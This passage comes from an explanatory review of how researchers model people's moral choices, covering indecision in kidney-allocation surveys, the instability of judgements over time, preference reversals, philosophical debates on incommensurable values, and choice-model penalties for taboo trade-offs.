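Undecided people don't seem to pick at random when forced to choose, so a modeller probably can't repair forced data by assuming that they do. If they did, splitting the coin answers evenly between the two patients should reproduce the forced results. That split gives the more popular patients 77% of the choices, but the forced group gave them 83%. Dropping the coin answers instead gives 89%. McElfresh and colleagues found both mismatches statistically significant, although their test treats a person's 15 answers as independent.

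If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that undecided people, when forced to choose, pick the more popular patient about 71% of the time. Most of them therefore lean toward one patient but would rather not act on it. McElfresh and colleagues correctly conclude that people can be undecided even when the options are not equal in value, but the options may still have to be close in value.

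In one example, two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who were forced to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most chose to flip a coin when they had that option. A hospital that relied on the forced answers would deny patients a kidney because of one extra drink a week, even though most of the people it had asked would have preferred a lottery.

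The second experiment tested five explanations of indecision. A person might be undecided when the patients' utilities are close, when they are far apart, when both patients are attractive candidates, when neither is, or when neither patient is better on every feature. Each participant compared 40 pairs of patients, and 106 people chose the coin at least once. Close utilities gave the best fit for 29 of them, two attractive candidates for 22, utilities far apart for 11, and no attractive candidate for 8. The fifth explanation fitted best for nobody. A neural network fitted best for 30 people, the standard logistic model for 5, and random answers for 1.

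These counts are a rough guide, since the researchers fitted each model to only 20 answers per person. The closeness model typically gave a new answer a probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for the logistic model. The counts also imply that 11 people were undecided because one patient was much better than the other, which is hard to believe. Still, Flanigan and Si say their notion of conflict combines the two leading explanations, so the human data give it some support.

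People may also choose the coin because they have a view about what the rule should be, rather than because they are undecided. McElfresh and colleagues note that some participants may have thought a lottery was the fair way to allocate the kidney. An experiment could separate these two reasons by offering "I can't decide" and "a lottery would be fairest" as different answers.

### What forcing costs

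How much damage forced answers do depends on how people choose when they are undecided. Flanigan and Si studied this by simulating 40 people, each with different weights on five features. They estimated each person's weights from forced choices between candidates, assuming the Bradley–Terry model. When undecided, the simulated people chose in one of three ways.

The table shows how much worse the learned rule's decisions were than the best possible ones, judged by the person's true weights. A loss of 100% would mean picking the worst candidate instead of the best. The average is over 300 random sets of five candidates, and the last column gives the largest loss possible for any set.

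| How undecided people choose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| By tossing a mental coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By the most important feature that settles the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| By picking the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because slightly wrong weights usually still pick the best candidate, or one nearly as good. The weights themselves were less accurate, with errors between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. In the second row, the computer nearly always gave too much weight to the person's most important feature. In the third, it wrongly treated a bias towards similar people as a set of values. Forced answers may therefore be good enough for routine choices, but they are a poor basis for telling people what they value, or for a rule that must never go badly wrong.

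### Letting people say that they can't decide

An undecided answer can be more informative than a choice. If the mountain rescuer would stay at work to save five people, we learn only that keeping the promise matters less than five lives. If the rescuer can't decide when two people are in danger, we learn that the promise matters about as much as two lives.

Flanigan and Si tested this in further simulations. They measured error as the sum of the mistakes in all five weights, which is at most 2. At a moderate level of indecision, a computer that used reports of indecision needed about 25 questions to get the error below 0.05. The table compares the errors after 100 questions.

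| What the computer learns from | Error after 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Choices and reports of indecision | 0.014 |
| Forced choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly | 0.16 |
| Choices only, with undecided answers thrown away | 0.34 |

Discarding undecided answers worked worst, partly because the remaining answers were a biased sample. Having people report conflict and indifference separately barely changed the speed of learning, so a single "can't decide" button would be enough. Forced choices worked best only when people were undecided about nearly everything, but the simulation assumed that their forced answers followed the Bradley–Terry model.

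The option to report indecision would probably help less with real people than with simulated ones. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, while real people might report indecision to avoid thinking. The computer also picked the most informative questions and had a correct model of how the simulated people decided. In the tests of weights to words, editing improved predictions less for real people than for simulated ones.

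Too many undecided answers can also leave a researcher with little to analyse. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 language models answer "depends" or "equal preference" in concrete dilemmas. Many of the models gave these answers very often, and their few remaining choices produced an unreliable ranking of their values. In a study of people, an experimenter could guard against this by asking undecided participants which option they lean towards.

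Adding a "can't decide" button would not reveal how people want a rule to behave overall, because someone who is undecided about one accident may or may not want an even split over a hundred. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe in words how the rule should behave, translating each description into a formula, and then estimating the weights from their choices. They have not tried this with people, and the translation could be difficult. "Treat men and women equally" might mean that the car should ignore gender, or that it should spare men and women equally often. If men cross against the signal more often and the car favours people who cross legally, ignoring gender will lead it to spare women more often.

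## Are moral judgements stable enough to model?

A modeller has to combine answers that a person gave at different moments. Fitting one set of weights to these answers assumes that the person's weights stayed the same throughout. If the mountain rescuer's weight on a broken promise is −1.2 in the first half of a survey and −2.4 in the second, the fitted weight will fall somewhere between the two and be wrong for both halves.

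A person can answer the same dilemma differently each time even if their weights are stable. With the rescuer's original weights, the probability of staying to save three people is 57%, so someone asked ten times should choose to stay about six times. A choice model therefore predicts that people will contradict themselves on close dilemmas. The model is wrong if they do so just as often on easy ones, or if their weights change.

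### Asking about the same patients again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient: child dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, drinks per day, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about two days apart on average. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

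Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people would not recognise them. In the two easiest, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. In the others, equal numbers of features favoured each patient. For example, one patient is obese and has no dependents, while the other has a normal weight and three dependents but drinks a little and has committed two violent crimes.

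The researchers measured response instability as the share of times a person departed from their more frequent answer. It averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the comparison, and was lowest for the two easy ones. The measure somewhat understates how inconsistent people are. Someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would, on average, depart from their more frequent answer only about 38% of the time, not 50%. The many people who dropped out may also have been less consistent than those who stayed.

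*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier studies with more sessions (ten over two weeks) but far fewer people (19 analysed in one study and 52 in the other). In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in three easy comparisons and 86% to 88% of the time in three hard ones. In one hard comparison, 53% of all answers favoured the same patient, but individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time. The nearly even split therefore mostly reflects disagreement between people with fairly settled views, rather than random answering. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

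In both projects, people wavered more when the model gave the two patients similar utilities, as a choice model predicts. Part of this could be an artefact, because inconsistent answers produce small weights, which make every comparison look close. Boerstler and colleagues rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size to avoid this, and still found a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the difference in utility on the hard comparisons.

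Moral judgements on topics other than kidneys can also be unstable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person for five, and to judge them again about a week later. Participants used a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not". On average, 14% switched sides of the scale, ranging from 8% for killing a patient for organs to 20% for diverting poisonous gas. Those who switched moved by an average of 3.6 points, so these were not just small shifts around the midpoint.

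This 14% is close to the figures for hard kidney comparisons, but it reflects greater consistency. The kidney figures measure how often one answer departs from a person's usual answer, while the 14% measures how often two answers differ, which happens whenever exactly one of them departs from the usual answer. If everyone gave their usual answer 92.5% of the time, two answers would differ 2 × 0.925 × 0.075, or about 14%, of the time.

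### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose someone picks patient A in a particular comparison 85% of the time, and nothing the modeller can observe explains the exceptions. A model that always predicts A will be right 85% of the time. If it predicts A only some of the time, with probability r, it will be right with probability

0.85r + 0.15(1 − r)

which is highest when r is 1. No fixed prediction for this comparison can be right more than 85% of the time, however good the model.

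A survey's accuracy ceiling is the average of its questions' ceilings. If people give their usual answer 99% of the time in 60% of the comparisons and 86% of the time in the rest, the ceiling is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.86 ≈ 94%. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, the six repeated comparisons imply a ceiling of about 93%, and the models of individual participants averaged 89% accuracy on a broader mix of comparisons. A better formula could therefore improve accuracy only slightly. This may be one reason why the linear model and the model with edited features both scored about 90% on kidney choices, even though they describe different ways of deciding.

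A good model can predict a person's answer better than their own previous answer does. Two answers match if both are usual or both are unusual, which happens about 75% of the time for the person above (0.85² + 0.15²). A model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 85% of the time.

The ceiling applies only to models that predict the same answer each time a person judges a dilemma. If someone picks A four times and then B six times, always predicting B is right 60% of the time, but a model that included the time of the switch could predict every answer. Someone who gives the same ten answers in no particular order has the same response instability, but no model could predict all of their answers.

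### Do the weights change too?

To look for changes in the weights, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected for agreement by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the stability is 0.6. Stability was lower for sessions that were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). This trend is better evidence of change than the amount of disagreement, because any two models fitted to 60 answers will disagree somewhat through sampling error, which should not grow with the time between sessions.

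Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much models fitted to different sessions would disagree even if a person never changed how they decide. They simulated a person who follows a fixed list of rules, always favouring the patient who has waited longer, then breaking ties by dependents, and so on. Models fitted to different sessions of this simulated person agreed 89% of the time. Models fitted to different sessions of the same real person agreed 80% of the time, and models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. The researchers conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

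But the simulated person never wavers. Someone with fixed weights who sometimes gives an unusual answer in a close case would also produce session models that differ more. A fairer baseline would be a simulated person with fixed weights who wavers as often as real people do. Without one, we can't tell how much of the nine-point gap comes from changing weights.

Keswani and colleagues also sorted people by whether their answers and their session models were more or less stable than the median. Both were stable for 147 people and both unstable for 153. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, using a neural network to calculate the utilities, to 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. A language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers together made more errors than this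 model in every group, and its gap between the stable and unstable groups was 5 points. The paper's summary gives these gaps as "5-16%", but they are in percentage points, so the relative increases in error are larger.

Some gap between the groups was inevitable, because the researchers had sorted people partly by how inconsistent their answers were. It is more revealing to fit a model to one session and use it to predict later ones. For the unstable group, prediction errors became more common with time in three of four such tests. For models fitted to the first session, the published regression implies that this group's error rate rose by about four percentage points between the tenth and 240th later questions, compared with about two points for the stable group. Over roughly a week, then, drift reduced accuracy by much less than the difference in accuracy between consistent and inconsistent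 people.

### When the task changes the ranking

Collecting more answers can average out random wavering, but it can't remove the effect of how the researcher asks the question. In an invented example, treatment A cures 50% of cancer patients but leaves them with painful mouth sores, while treatment B cures 42% and prevents the sores. A person asked which is more ethical to fund chooses B. In a matching task, the researcher hides A's cure rate and asks the same person what rate would make the two treatments equally ethical to fund. The person answers 46%. Since A cures 50%, this answer implies that funding A is more ethical, which contradicts the person's choice of B.

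This is a preference reversal. It affects even the rate at which a person trades one consideration for another, which is usually the safest thing to infer from a choice model. The person's choice implies that avoiding the sores is worth more than eight percentage points of cures, but their matching answer implies that it is worth only four.

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, gave 138 students both kinds of task, at least 13 days apart. The students favoured the more effective treatment 44% of the time when they chose between treatments or rated them, and 59% of the time in the matching task. About 29% of the pairs of answers reversed in the direction the researchers predicted, and about 17% in the opposite direction. Ordinary wavering could explain many of these reversals, but not why one direction was so much more common.

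The students' choices agreed with their answers in the matching task only about 55% of the time. Unrelated answers with the same overall percentages would agree about 49% of the time, so a student's choice was of very little use for predicting their matching answer.

The effect is larger when the numbers differ more. *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023) compares killing one person through direct violence to save 100 with killing one indirectly to save five. Among 134 students who did both tasks about two weeks apart, 53% of choices and ratings favoured the direct killing, against 86% of matching answers. In another experiment, people who saw only one kind of killing rated the direct kind clearly worse (0.13 against 1.32 on average), while people who saw both side by side rated them about equally (0.59 and 0.50).

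One explanation is that the matching task makes people compare numbers, while vivid suffering or violence can dominate their judgement when they choose between options. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) conclude from six studies that people at least sometimes construct a moral judgement on the spot, to suit the task.

Alternatively, matching may be a poor way to measure moral judgements. Someone who thinks direct killing is wrong however many people it saves cannot express that view with any number, yet any number below 100 counts as favouring direct killing. People may also start from the number they can see and adjust it too little.

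People's answers can still be consistent within a single kind of task. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that human moral choices are transitive, meaning that someone who finds A worse than B, and B worse than C, generally finds A worse than C. A model fitted to choices may therefore capture something real about how a person chooses, even if it does not predict their answers in a matching task.

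### Tiredness or a change of mind?

People may also answer differently because they were not paying attention, got tired, or thought again and changed their minds. A modeller would want to ignore the effects of tiredness but update the model to reflect a considered change. The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Expected pattern in repeated answers |
|---|---|
| Inattention | Unusual answers are quick and also occur in easy comparisons |
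| Fatigue | Answers become simpler or more erratic during a session and recover after a rest |
| Learning or reflection | The change lasts, and the person can give a reason for it |
| A close call with fixed weights | Answers go back and forth, slowly, and mostly in hard comparisons |

Inattention does not explain the inconsistency in the kidney data well. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people hardly ever changed their answers on easy comparisons, and on the hard ones their unusual answers took longer than their usual ones (a median of 8 seconds versus 6 or less in two comparisons, and a similar gap in the third). Excluding quick answers did not make people look more stable. Accidental choices were probably rare, because participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

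Reflection does not explain most of the changes in the sacrificial dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round. A considered change should last, but people who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again. Only 16% reported changing their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and those of them who did switch accounted for about 19% of the switches. However, the researchers gave participants no new arguments, so the study doesn't show how often people change their minds when they deliberate, although some people did when interviewers asked them about kidneys.

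These results best fit the explanation that people waver on close calls, and this wavering can include indecision. But some of the changes Keswani and colleagues found are harder to interpret. People with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. They might have been saving effort or have worked out what they cared about.

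Choices alone often can't show whether someone's values have changed or they are just saving effort. Suppose someone considers both dependents and years of life in the first session but only years of life in the last. They would make the same choices whether they were tired but still cared about dependents or had decided that dependents were irrelevant. At the end of the study, the people who relied on few features still rated relatively many as important. This suggests that they were saving effort, but people may also rate a feature as important because they think they ought to.

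Changing the conditions would give better evidence. Tired people should return to their earlier weights after a rest or with fewer questions, but people who have learned something should not. A researcher could also show participants two of their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by and why. Comparing the start and end of each session would help too, because fatigue should fade between sessions and learning should last, although boredom with the whole study could also last.

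### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

Instability causes particular trouble for active learning, in which a computer uses a person's earlier answers to pick the next question, because the most informative questions are often the ones people answer least consistently. If the mountain rescuer would stay for five people but not for one, asking about ten would add little. A question about two or three would reveal more about the rate of exchange. But with the rescuer's weights, the usual answer has a probability of only 55% for two people, compared with 98% for ten.

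*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* tests the consequences on simulated people. It compares two methods of choosing questions with asking random ones, over up to 50 questions per person. The first method picks the comparison closest to the point where the current model would switch options. The second, a Bayesian method, keeps track of many plausible sets of weights and picks the comparison whose answer should best narrow them down.

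When noise affected only the simulated person's answers and the weights stayed fixed, the Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning. When the weights varied randomly from question to question, active learning had little or no advantage unless the variation was small.

In other simulations, the weights changed once, partway through. Some simulated people dropped all but one feature, others began to use more, and others switched to completely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions. Even after a complete switch, this took no more than 20 questions on average. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. By then, the computer had chosen many questions to estimate weights that the person no longer had.

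Using the wrong kind of model also removed much of the benefit. When simulated people followed if-then rules or considered features missing from the model, the computer predicted less accurately which questions would be informative.

One remedy is to discard the first few answers or give more weight to recent ones. This suits someone who is still working out what they think, but if someone is getting tired, it discards or discounts their best answers. Repeating a few questions would show how much a person wavers, and mixing in some randomly chosen ones would reduce the computer's reliance on its early estimates.

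## Can moral values be measured on one scale?

A choice model gives each option a single number, its utility. For any two options, either one number is higher or the two are equal, so using the model means assuming that all moral values fit on one scale. A person could object to being described this way even if they answered every dilemma the same way each time. Philosophers have argued about the assumption for more than two centuries.

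### Calculation or judgement

Jeremy Bentham believed that moral values could be measured on a single scale. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he proposed judging an act by the pleasures and pains it causes. Each pleasure or pain counts according to its intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time and likelihood of leading to others. The act's overall value is the total pleasure minus the total pain for everyone affected. Bentham didn't expect people to do this calculation before every decision, but he thought their judgements would be more exact the closer they came to it.

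Bentham meant the total to measure what makes an act right, whereas a choice model's utility only summarises someone's choices.

W. D. Ross thought pleasure was only one of the things that matter. *The Right and the Good* (1930) lists several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning kindness, helping others and not injuring them. Ross thought that when these duties conflict, one course of action is usually right, but no general ranking or formula identifies it. In his view, people have to judge each case as a whole and can't prove that they are correct. He made one partial exception, holding that the duty not to injure others is normally stricter than the duty to help them.

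Someone can reject fixed weights and still think that options can be compared. If the mountain rescuer's promise conflicts with saving three lives, Ross would expect one of the two to matter more in that case. A more radical view is that sometimes neither option is better, yet they are not equally good.

### A small improvement that changes nothing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates the best-known argument for this view with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

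A moral example works the same way. During the Second World War, a pupil of Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French Forces in England and staying at home with his mother, who depended on him. Let A be staying, B be joining, and A-plus be staying, but in a slightly warmer flat.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A-plus is better than A.
3. A-plus is not better than B.

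If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A-plus is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equally good.

No assignment of single utilities can represent these three judgements. The first requires U(A) = U(B), because otherwise one option would be better. The second requires U(A-plus) > U(A). Together they imply that U(A-plus) > U(B), which contradicts the third.

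The example is also a problem for the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pupil would choose A over B half the time and A-plus over A 95% of the time. The differences in utility are then 0 and 2.94, so the model must predict that he chooses A-plus over B 95% of the time. But the warmer flat would hardly affect the choice of someone torn between his mother and his country, who might choose A-plus over B 51% of the time. Giving warmth a smaller weight would correct this prediction, but the model would then predict that he is almost as likely to choose a cold flat as a warm one.

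A modeller can account for this pattern of choices while still giving each option a single utility. The two versions of staying are so similar that the random parts of their utilities may be nearly the same. These parts then cancel out when the two versions are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with joining. The pattern is therefore evidence against the Bradley–Terry formula, but it doesn't prove that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to others.

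### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Philosophers usually call two options "incommensurable" if neither is better and they are not equally good. But Chang (2013) notes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that the word has covered "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Raz thought such options are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them.

Raz thought that refusing to compare some values with others is part of having them. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that a person who is willing to put a price on companionship is not capable of having it. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more than any amount of money, since that would mean that anyone who took the money was acting against reason. Ruth Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability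 depend on social conventions, such as what people in a particular society expect of a marriage.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they worked in such different fields that calling them equal seems wrong. To show that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable, every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

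Arguments that rely on many tiny steps deserve suspicion. For example, losing one hair never seems to make a person bald, but losing enough hairs does.

John Broome replies that "better" is vague, just as "bald" is. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that staying is better than joining. Every way of making "better" precise either ranks one option higher or makes them equal, but different ways give different results. The small-improvement argument then fails at its first step, because it isn't true that neither option is better.

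Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. Suppose the mother's situation gradually improves until staying is clearly better than joining. If the options were incommensurable for part of this series, the end of that part would presumably be blurred. In the blurred area, it would be false that joining is better but unclear whether staying is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that if it is false that one option is better and not false that the other is, then the other is better. Staying would therefore be better throughout the blurred area, which would make the boundary sharp, so Broome concludes that no part of the series is incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle. A simpler argument for Broome's view is that everybody already accepts that words are vague, so a fourth relation is unnecessary.

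A range of weights can represent the pupil's judgements where a single utility can't. Suppose staying scores 10 for his mother and 2 for his country, while joining scores 4 for his mother and 8 for his country. The warmer flat raises staying's score for his mother to 10.5. The weights on mother and country add up to 1.

| Weight on mother | Stay (A) | Stay, warmer flat (A-plus) | Join (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
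| 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.25 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.6 |

Suppose one option is better than another only when it scores higher at every weight in the range. Then A-plus is better than A, but neither is better or worse than B.

Broome could read the rows as different ways of making "better" precise. They also fit Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposal that one option is better if reason requires us to prefer it, and two are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. Someone who thinks there is a right weight but we don't know it could use the same table. People's choices alone therefore can't settle the philosophical dispute, but they could show that a range of weights describes someone better than a single weight does. Such a range would not shrink as the person answered more questions, as it would if it came only from too little data.

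If reason permits either choice, a series of permissible choices can leave someone worse off. The musician could switch to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical one, and then pay to get the original musical career back. Broome replies that people may change their minds if they disown the earlier choice, but can't endorse both choices at once. Chang thinks committing to one of two options that are on a par creates a new reason to stick to it.

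### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem shows that choices with certain kinds of consistency can be described as if they maximized a utility. The simplest version covers a finite list of options and has two conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them equally.
- Transitivity: if the person ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, they rank X at least as high as Z.

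We can prove this by giving each option a utility equal to the number of options on the list, including itself, that rank no higher than it does. A higher-ranked option always has a higher utility, so choosing the highest-ranked option is the same as choosing the one with the highest utility.

Suppose a different rescuer always keeps a promise if it can be kept, and only then considers how many people will be saved.

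| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| Keep the promise, save two | 4 |
| Keep the promise, save nobody | 3 |
| Break the promise, save five | 2 |
| Break the promise, save one | 1 |

This rescuer follows two rules in order and never adds anything up, but still chooses as if maximizing a utility. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a person calculates. It also doesn't show that only consequences matter to them, since this rescuer would let five people die to keep a promise. The consistency test that Guzmán and colleagues applied to the war dilemma has the same limits.

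The theorem also assumes completeness, which is exactly what the small-improvement argument challenges and what a survey with forced choices can't test.

The numbers in the table show only the order of the options, not how much more one matters than another, so replacing 4 with 400 would change nothing. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a stronger theorem about choices between gambles, which also fixes the relative sizes of the differences between options. One of its extra conditions is that a person would accept a small enough risk of any outcome, however bad, for the sake of something better. A rescuer who would accept no risk at all of breaking a promise, even to save two more people, violates this condition.

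### Can every moral theory be about maximizing?

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. It seems to conflict with rules of ordinary morality, such as the rule that you shouldn't break a promise even to prevent two strangers from breaking theirs. Some philosophers reply by "consequentializing" the rule. They count your breaking a promise as part of the outcome and rank outcomes from your point of view, so that your breaking one promise is worse than two other people breaking theirs. Keeping your promise then has the best outcome.

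Douglas Portmore defends this approach because it matches most people's verdicts about promises and killing while keeping the idea that doing what is best can't be wrong.

Critics object that it gets the explanation backwards. If I promised to help you move house, I should come because I owe it to you. If I rank the outcomes by first working out what I ought to do, the ranking can't explain why I ought to do it. The objection seems right about explanations. For example, the utilities in the table came from the promise-keeping rescuer's rules, so they can't be the reason for following those rules.

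Some moral views also can't be represented as maximizing value on one scale. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. Someone might think that whatever she does is wrong. A maximizing theory cannot imply this, because any complete and transitive ranking of her three options has at least one at the top, and the theory must permit any option at the top.

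### Refusing to trade

Many people reject the idea of a rate of exchange between certain values. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) call values "protected" if people refuse to trade them off against others, particularly economic ones. They suggest that these values are rules about actions rather than very strong preferences about outcomes.

This theory explains some otherwise puzzling answers. People with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, and that they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests even if the purchase would have no effect. *Protected values and omission bias*, by Ritov and Baron, reports three experiments in which people with protected values were especially opposed to harmful acts compared with harmful omissions. For instance, they were less willing to destroy one forest to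 save several others, whereas a large weight on forests would make people more willing.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how firmly people hold these views. They interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or dumping a factory's waste in a river. In 57% of their answers, the students called the action unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine benefits that would justify the action. The students could think of such benefits for about half of the protected values, but changed only about 10% of their original answers.

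Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values yield when challenged, but the interviews alone support this only weakly, since most answers didn't change. Their other experiments are more convincing. In an online survey, 50 people could choose several responses to each action. In 38% of cases, they said they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable. They would accept it to save a human life in 30% of cases, and for economic benefits in 11%. In further experiments, fewer people treated a value as protected when the harm was small or unlikely. When two protected values conflicted, people resolved the conflict much as they would any other.

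Infinite weights could not produce these results. Even a tiny chance of an infinite loss would outweigh every ordinary benefit, and a conflict between two infinitely weighted values would have no answer.

### Trade-offs that people condemn

People find some trade-offs shameful even to consider. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important and therefore forbids comparing with ordinary goods. Trading a sacred value for an ordinary one is a taboo trade-off. The paper's theory predicts that people will be outraged at anyone who considers such a trade, and will engage in "moral cleansing", such as volunteering for a good cause, to reaffirm their own values.

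In one experiment, political activists reacted to ordinary transactions, such as paying for a gardener, and to taboo ones, such as selling body organs or votes. In another, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy. In the taboo version, he could instead spend the money on other things, such as equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he could instead save another child, so two sacred values conflicted. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

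The taboo trade-offs provoked both outrage and moral cleansing. Readers thought worse of Robert if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so immediately. But when he had to choose between the boy and another child, they thought better of him if he took a long time to decide.

Readers seem to have inferred from Robert's hesitation that he had nearly chosen the money. In drift-diffusion models, a slow decision can likewise mean that the options were nearly equal. A choice model fitted only to Robert's decisions would not capture how close the decision was, because he saved the boy in both cases.

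Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that although taboo trade-offs provoke outrage, people often accept them when they are described as routine or tragic. In one survey, a government planned to spend $100 million less on cleaning up hazardous waste, which would save 200 lives instead of 400. Support ranged from 35% to 72%, depending on the wording. Telling people that the government had concluded the decision was morally right raised support considerably.

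### Adding a penalty to the choice model

Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, built this reluctance into a choice model. They asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 national transport schemes. Each scheme would raise or lower four things: car tax (by €300 a year), travel time (by 20 minutes per working day), serious injuries (by 100 a year) and deaths (by five a year). The utility of a scheme is

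U = Σ w(k) × x(k) + τ × T

where x(k) is 1 if quantity k goes up and −1 if it goes down. T is 1 if the scheme makes the roads more dangerous in either respect while also lowering tax or travel time, and 0 otherwise. The number τ is the penalty for a taboo trade-off. Paying more tax to save lives carries no penalty.

Take the scheme that lowers tax and travel time but increases injuries and deaths. Its fitted utility without the penalty is

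1.05 + 0.57 − 1.01 − 0.69 = −0.08

A general preference for keeping things as they are counts against the scheme by a further 0.63, so predicted support is 33%. The estimated penalty of −0.44 reduces this to 24%. Actual support was 29%. An additive model without a penalty predicted 21%, because it could represent the aversion only through larger weights on injuries and deaths.

The evidence for an average penalty is thin. The penalty was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which assumed in advance that any effect would be negative. Including it reduced the average error in predicted support from 3.7 to 2.7 percentage points for schemes with a taboo trade-off, but the published figures imply slightly worse predictions for the other schemes.

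The model fitted much better when Chorus and colleagues let the penalty differ between people. The average penalty in this version was −0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.53. If the penalties follow a normal distribution, as this version assumes, about a third of people have a positive value and are drawn to taboo trade-offs. The penalty term may therefore capture other differences between people. The researchers didn't ask whether participants considered any of the four quantities sacred, and participants didn't find taboo choices harder than other choices with similar trade-offs.

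*Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty in two larger experiments on Dutch health policy. In one, 708 people chose between insurance policies that differed in monthly premiums and patient deaths, and the penalties were clear. In the other, 691 people chose between policies on organ transplants, and there was no penalty on average. When the researchers divided these people into four groups, they found weak evidence of a penalty in one group, about 16% of the sample.

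In the insurance experiment, adding the penalty lowered the estimated amount people would pay to save 1,000 lives from €1.98 a month to €0.57. They would also pay about €20 to avoid lowering premiums at the cost of lives. But a fixed penalty would also fit people who prefer the policy with fewer deaths and give little weight to how many fewer there are. As with the forests, such people may be following a rule, or they may just find large numbers hard to compare.

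How a government interprets the penalty for taboo trade-offs could change which policy it chooses. Suppose policy A lowers premiums by €5 a month and leads to 5,000 more deaths, while policy B raises them by €15 a month and leads to 10,000 fewer. The fitted weights predict that 60% of people will choose B if the penalty is included, and 37% if it is left out and the other weights stay the same. Chorus and colleagues point out that citizens may not feel the discomfort of a taboo trade-off if the government makes it for them. A government that ignored the penalty for this reason would choose A. But if the penalty reflects a belief that lives shouldn't be traded for money, that belief applies to the government's decision too, and ignoring it would misrepresent what people think.

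Either way, the penalty model does not describe people who refuse to trade, because it gives breaking the taboo a finite penalty that a large enough tax cut would outweigh.

### Setting a rate anyway

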